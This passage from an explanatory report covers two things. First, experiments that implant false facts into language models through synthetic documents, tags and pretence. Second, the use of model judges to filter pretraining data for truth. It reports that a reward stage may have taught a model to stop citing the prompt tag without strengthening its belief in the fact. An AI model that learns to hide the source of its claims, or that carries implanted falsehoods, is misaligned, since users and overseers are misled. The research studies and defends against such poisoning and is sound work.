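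They then tested the model on false facts it had never trained on. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. In another test, the user twice told the model it was wrong. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on a single fact generally kept asserting that fact more often.

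The trained model's internal activity also stopped separating the false facts from the true ones. Just after the tag, the falsity count was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Training also partly affected text outside the tag. For simple, untagged false statements in the prompt, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with lenses fitted separately to each trained model and got similar results.

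Training a model to accept false claims could damage its general ability to tell what is real. To test this, the researchers asked the model whether things were real or fictional, with no fact in the prompt, and measured the probability that it would answer "real". Half the items in one set were invented for the test, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The others were real things of the same kind, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy. A second set included famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts.

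| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference | Famous fictional things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.8% | 93.8 points | 0.2% |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 96.3% | 34.3% | 62.0 | 6.3% |
| Trained with the tag | 95.8% | 11.6% | 84.2 | 0.9% |

All the models still recognised real things. Training mainly weakened their doubt about unfamiliar names, and the effect was about three times as large in the models trained on one false fact as in the model trained with the tag. Synthetic documents often support their claims with invented experts and institutions, so a model trained on them may learn to treat unknown names as real. Training had less effect on how the models judged famous fiction, presumably because the original training data included so much text that treats places like Hogwarts as fictional.

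The tag may have helped by letting the model predict false documents without changing its predictions about everything else. But the training with the tag also included ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers, which could explain part of the model's advantage.

How well the tag contained the false claims also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. At the lowest of three rates, the model's belief in the false facts stayed at its original level when the tag was absent. At the two higher rates, the model came to believe them without the tag as well. Any frame that seems to contain a falsehood, including pretence, may therefore fail to do so under different training settings.

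The study also added a stage that rewarded the model for acting on a false fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the share of conversations in which the model did not give in to the user from 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, most of the apparent belief after training on the documents was shallower. The model acted on the fact about 90% of the time overall, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

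### One document among billions

These experiments train a model intensively on a single claim or a single kind of document, which is very different from training on a false page once during pretraining. In Slocum's main experiments, half the documents were about the same claim. The 20 million tokens about that claim would be 1/8,000 of even the small 160-billion-token pretraining run in the experiment with website names. A typical false claim makes up a far smaller share of pretraining data, and other pages may contradict it.

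Such concentrated training also has side effects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, from which simple tools can identify the subject. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues trained small models on the synthetic documents alone, the difference between their activity and the original model's pointed to the implanted fact, even while the models processed unrelated web pages. Mixing in ordinary text and adding the marker made models less likely to bring the fact up, though still more likely than normal.

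Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, which suggests that one false page would usually do little. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using more distinct ones, given the same total amount of training. But for one egregious fact, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief on direct questions from 80% to 50%. These figures come from fine-tuning a finished chat model with a small set of added parameters, so they are not estimates of how many copies a claim would need in pretraining.

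Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or increased with size, and the method worked especially well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study. But the labelled and pretence experiments used older models than the strongest ones of late 2026, and Sutradhar and Roger tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters.

Pretraining also starts with a model that knows almost nothing, so early on it has no grounds for rejecting false claims and may not yet understand labels that mark documents as false. The Llama model in these experiments had already been trained on text about cakes, gravity and the Kansas vote, which gave it grounds for rejecting the false versions. A direct test would add a few false documents labelled as false at different points in a full pretraining run, along with unlabelled documents making comparable claims,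 and compare what the finished model believes.

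## Using a model to judge its own training data

A developer can ask a model to judge texts before training, although nobody asks it to do so during training. The model scores the candidate texts, and the developer uses the scores to choose what that model or its successor will learn from. Developers already filter training data this way on a huge scale, but they mostly ask whether a text is educational or well written, and seldom whether it is true.

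### What the scores measure

Most later systems follow the pattern of *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which started with 15 trillion tokens of web text and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running a large model on every page would be very expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that running Gemini Flash on the filtered collection alone would cost about $46 million. The FineWeb team therefore trained a much smaller program to predict Llama's scores, ran it on every page and kept those that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

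Under this prompt, Llama gives a page one point for basic information on educational topics, even if the page also contains advertisements. It adds points if the page suits a school curriculum, reads clearly and resembles a textbook chapter. None of these points requires the page to be accurate, so a clear lesson that gives the wrong temperature for baking a cake could score 5. Llama may lower the score for errors it detects, but the prompt contains no instruction to check for them.

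A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, text that a judge model selected from FineWeb as school material, scored 57% on ARC, a test of school science. A model trained on the same amount of FineWeb scored 46%. Some of the gain may come from the overlap between the selected material and the test's subject.

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler method called Ask-LLM. A model is asked whether a text would be informative for pretraining a language model, meaning that it is well formatted, contains "some usable knowledge of the world" and has no harmful content. The text's score is the probability that the model answers "yes". Models trained on the highest-scoring texts did better than models trained on the whole collection, even when Ask-LLM had rejected 90% of it. The scoring models were versions of T5, which was originally pretrained on the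 same collection, so they were probably scoring texts they had learned from.

Later systems use narrower questions. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that asking a model about overall quality can produce inconsistent labels, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores German pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 14 criteria, including one called "accuracy". Texts score well on it if they have few errors of grammar, reference and spelling, so a well-written but false text could get the top score.

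*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single score with 18 labels. Several large models labelled a sample of documents, following instructions about 8,000 words long, and the researchers trained small models to reproduce the labels. The largest of these small models, with 4 billion parameters, has labelled more than three billion documents. None of the labels measures truth, but those for commercial bias and content type record part of why a text exists. The researchers used the labels to check Nemotron-CC, a collection that sorts web pages into five quality tiers, and found some pure marketing pages even in its "high" tier.

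*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) comes closer to truth. One of its 12 labels, technical correctness, runs from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". The top level also calls for formal proofs and mastery of the material, so an accurate bus timetable would not reach it. Model judges also agreed less about correctness than about most other labels. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

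κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often two judges agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. κ is therefore 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the researchers compared three candidate judges with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on random pages, κ was 0.86 to 0.90 for judging a page's broad type but only 0.52 to 0.60 for judging its technical correctness.

### Claim, source or purpose

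The most direct way to filter training data for truth is to ask the judge about a document's claims. *AutoData* (2026) has Gemini 3 Flash list clearly wrong dates, numbers, names and events in a document, quote each one and explain the mistake. It instructs the model to list only errors it is confident about, because false alarms are worse than misses. This works only for subjects the model has learned about. It could also wrongly flag an article that debunks a myth, since the article may quote the myth word for word. The prompt should therefore cover only statements that the text presents as true.

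Asking about the source requires less knowledge of the subject, but models' ratings of news sites matched the reference scores only moderately well. Asking about the purpose may be easier still, because a judge can recognise a sales page or a satirical article without knowing any of the facts in it. The agreement on page types suggests that models do this fairly consistently. But a judge that asked only about purpose would probably have labelled the bixonimania preprints as academic research.

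The developer also has to decide whether to keep each page's web address. Hiding the address from the model makes sense when the model is judging the page's claims, because a famous name then can't sway its answer. But discarding the address makes later corrections harder. When the journal retracted its article on dark circles, a developer who had kept the addresses could have found that page and removed it. Addresses also helped models learn faster in some pretraining experiments.

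The developer can delete a flagged text, train on it less often, rewrite it, or keep it with a label. The choice depends heavily on how often the model's judgments are wrong.

### How many sound texts a filter removes

Suppose a developer has a million documents, and 3% of them contain a material falsehood. The judge flags 80% of these and 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 24,000 of the 30,000 false documents and 48,500 of the 970,000 sound ones, or 72,500 in all. If the developer deletes the flagged documents, 6,000 false documents remain among 927,500, or 0.65%, but about two-thirds of the deleted documents were sound.

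| False documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged documents that are false | Falsehoods in what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 72,500 | 33% | 0.65% |
| 80% | 1% | 33,700 | 71% | 0.62% |
| 46% | 5% | 62,300 | 22% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 51,500 | 6% | 2.8% |

Cutting the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% keeps 38,800 more sound documents but hardly changes the share of the remaining documents that are false. That share depends mostly on how many false documents the judge catches.

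The 80% is probably optimistic for small errors of fact. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, then planted similar errors, such as wrong names, dates and units, in other articles. Without looking anything up, GPT-5.4 found 46.1% of the sentences that contained an error, and 41.7% of the sentences it flagged did contain one. The second figure would be much lower in an ordinary collection, because about nine in ten of the test articles had a planted error. The third row of the table uses the 46.1%, although a rate for sentences is only a rough guide to a rate for documents.

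GPT-5.4 did far worse on 147 errors that the newspaper had really made. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, fell from 43.8% to 10.6%. Professional editors had missed these errors, and spotting some of them required knowing, for example, how a particular manager's name is written. A model would probably catch a false cure or a conspiracy theory more easily.

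The 3% is harder to replace with a measurement. Iwamoto and colleagues started from articles that the newspaper had corrected, which gives no error rate for newspapers as a whole. For *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model sorted 10,000 documents from each of three sources by whether they contained a factual error, and it found more errors in machine-written documents than in real ones. But a count like this includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed. If the judge flags a share f of all documents, catches a share c of the false ones and wrongly flags a share a of the sound ones, the true share of false documents is:

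p = (f − a) / (c − a)

In the example, f is 7.25%, so p is 2.25/75, or 3%. Using the flagged share as the error rate would more than double the estimate. To estimate c and a, people have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged documents against other evidence. A flag is also more likely to be correct when the base rate is higher. With the judge in the first row, 14% of flagged documents would be false if the base rate were 1%, and 64% if it were 10%.

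### When the judge has learned the same mistake

A model that learned a falsehood in training will tend to make the same error on every document it judges about that subject. Suppose that, of 100 documents about some fact, 60 repeat a popular mistake and 40 are correct. A model that learned the right answer might flag as false 80% of the mistaken documents and 5% of the correct ones. A model that learned the mistake might instead flag 5% of the mistaken documents and 80% of the correct ones.

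| Filter | Mistaken documents kept | Correct documents kept | Share that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Judge that knows the right answer | 12 | 38 | 24% |
| Judge that has learned the mistake | 57 | 8 | 88% |

If a successor is trained on the last row's documents and filters them again in the same way, the share rises to 97%. Krestnikov's models favoured whichever consistent answer was more common in their training data, so the filter could determine what the successor tells users. The two judges could still have the same average accuracy across the collection, just as the newspaper's 99% accuracy hid the reporter who owned a lottery ticket.

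Training can also change how a model judges text. Llama rated synthetic documents as more human after training on them, so a filter that relied on such ratings would become less likely to catch them.

Models clearly pick up other preferences from their training data. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell apart three collections of web text, including FineWeb-Edu. They then ran it on text written by models each trained on one of the collections. It identified the right collection 89% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject, so this is evidence that models inherit a filter's preferences, but not that they inherit its factual mistakes.

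The opposite problem is that a judge may reject new truths. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a judge trained on the medical texts of the time would probably have flagged the first reports that a bacterium caused them. That judgment could have been reasonable, because a surprising claim, like the white ball from the urn, can be improbable after one report and probable after four independent ones. But a filter that considers each document separately and deletes any claim it rates below 50% would delete all four reports, so the successor would be trained without the evidence that should have changed its answer.

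*A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that fixed data curation copes poorly with changing facts. Telling the judge to flag only errors it is confident about, as *AutoData* does, gives some protection, but it won't help if the judge is confident about something that has changed since its training.

### Evidence from outside the judge

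One remedy is to check claims against a reference work. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used Wikipedia for this and notes that a true claim can be marked unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it or because the program comparing the two texts misses the support. A developer who deleted every unsupported claim would lose many true ones on obscure subjects, so it is safer to delete only what the reference contradicts. The judge's own opinion is also worth considering, because the judge has learned the truth on most subjects and the same paper found that models' internal beliefs can improve factuality.

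A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose 30,000 of a million documents are false, and each judge flags 80% of the false documents and 5% of the sound ones. Deleting only the documents that both judges flag removes 19,200 false documents and 2,425 sound ones, and 1.1% of what remains is false. Deleting every document that either judge flags lowers that to 0.14% but removes 94,575 sound ones. If both judges learned the same mistakes from the same web pages, the second would add very little.

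Agreement between models therefore can't establish that they are right. Idahl and colleagues compared their small models with Gemini 3 Pro, and warn that all of these models may share errors that only human checkers would reveal. *Essential-Web* used six people to label subject, page type, reasoning and education level, but not technical correctness. Each of them agreed with the model judges more than with the other people.

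Records of what happened to a source's earlier claims are more independent, because they don't rely on the judge's memory. Retraction notices, published corrections and trial registers could supply these records if the developer has kept the addresses. The experiment with the two villagers' river forecasts showed that models can make some use of such a record.

### What a model loses when texts disappear

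Filtering changes which kinds of writing a model predicts well. The FineWeb team measured this with perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

| Text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
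| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

These figures don't measure how well either model identifies falsehoods. But a model trained on few forum jokes may be less likely to identify advice to put glue on pizza as a joke. Deleting novels and film reviews would remove the text that probably taught models that Hogwarts is fictional. A model also needs examples of careless authors' writing to learn how it differs from that of careful ones.

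Removing false texts may not stop a model from giving false answers. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual errors mainly to the uneven coverage of facts in the training data and to pretraining itself, not to polluted data. If that is right, a model may get an obscure date wrong because few pages mention it. Deleting accurate pages by mistake would reduce that coverage further.

### Delete, down-weight, rewrite or annotate

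Deletion makes most sense for large batches of text with a common origin, such as the 40,000 articles about baking cakes at 450°F. Notices stating that such documents were false did little to stop models from learning the more plausible claims, and the documents contain little else worth learning. Deletion is a poor choice for isolated pages when two-thirds of the flagged pages are sound. A strict filter can also remove a lot of good text. *LittleLearner* used a filter meant to keep only material suitable for children up to about age 11. It excluded nearly everything more advanced but kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable documents in two tests. That loss was reasonable for an experiment that needed a sharp boundary, but it would be harder to justify for a general model.

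Down-weighting keeps a doubtful text in the collection but reduces its influence. If the developer in the example trains on flagged documents a quarter as often as on the others, falsehoods make up about 1.3% of the training text, compared with 3% before filtering and 0.65% after deletion. The 48,500 sound documents that the judge flagged by mistake still contribute, and so do early reports of new truths. But the model also still trains on the false claims, and it may learn one that enough pages repeat.

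A model could correct the temperature in a recipe and keep everything else. This works only if the model knows the right temperature, and a wrong correction would add a new falsehood. Rewriting can also remove useful cues. If a model polishes the prose of a hoax without recognizing the hoax, its successor won't see the amateurish style that might have exposed it. Some traces of a text's source survive rewriting. When Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini rewrite texts from two web collections, a classifier could still tell the collections apart 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the instructions, compared with 87% for the originals.

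Labelling documents without deleting any lets a developer change the selection later. *Essential-Web* assembled collections for mathematics, medicine and other subjects by changing a filter on the existing labels, which takes minutes. If a judge turns out to have learned a mistake, the developer can label the documents again, which would be impossible if they had been deleted. Labelling is quick with small models. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 processors, though they had not yet tested whether filtering by their labels produces a better model.

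Labels stored beside the documents only help developers choose what to train on. Putting them into the training text, where the model reads them too, is riskier because the notices about false documents worked so poorly. The tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment did affect what a model absorbed, but only after training in which one tag went with useful definitions. To compare the policies, a developer could train one model with the flagged documents deleted and another with the same documents labelled, then test both on the disputed claims and on hoaxes that neither had seen. Until someone does this, the developer with a million documents would do best to keep labels and addresses for all of them, delete only batches known to share a false origin, and train less often on the other flagged pages.
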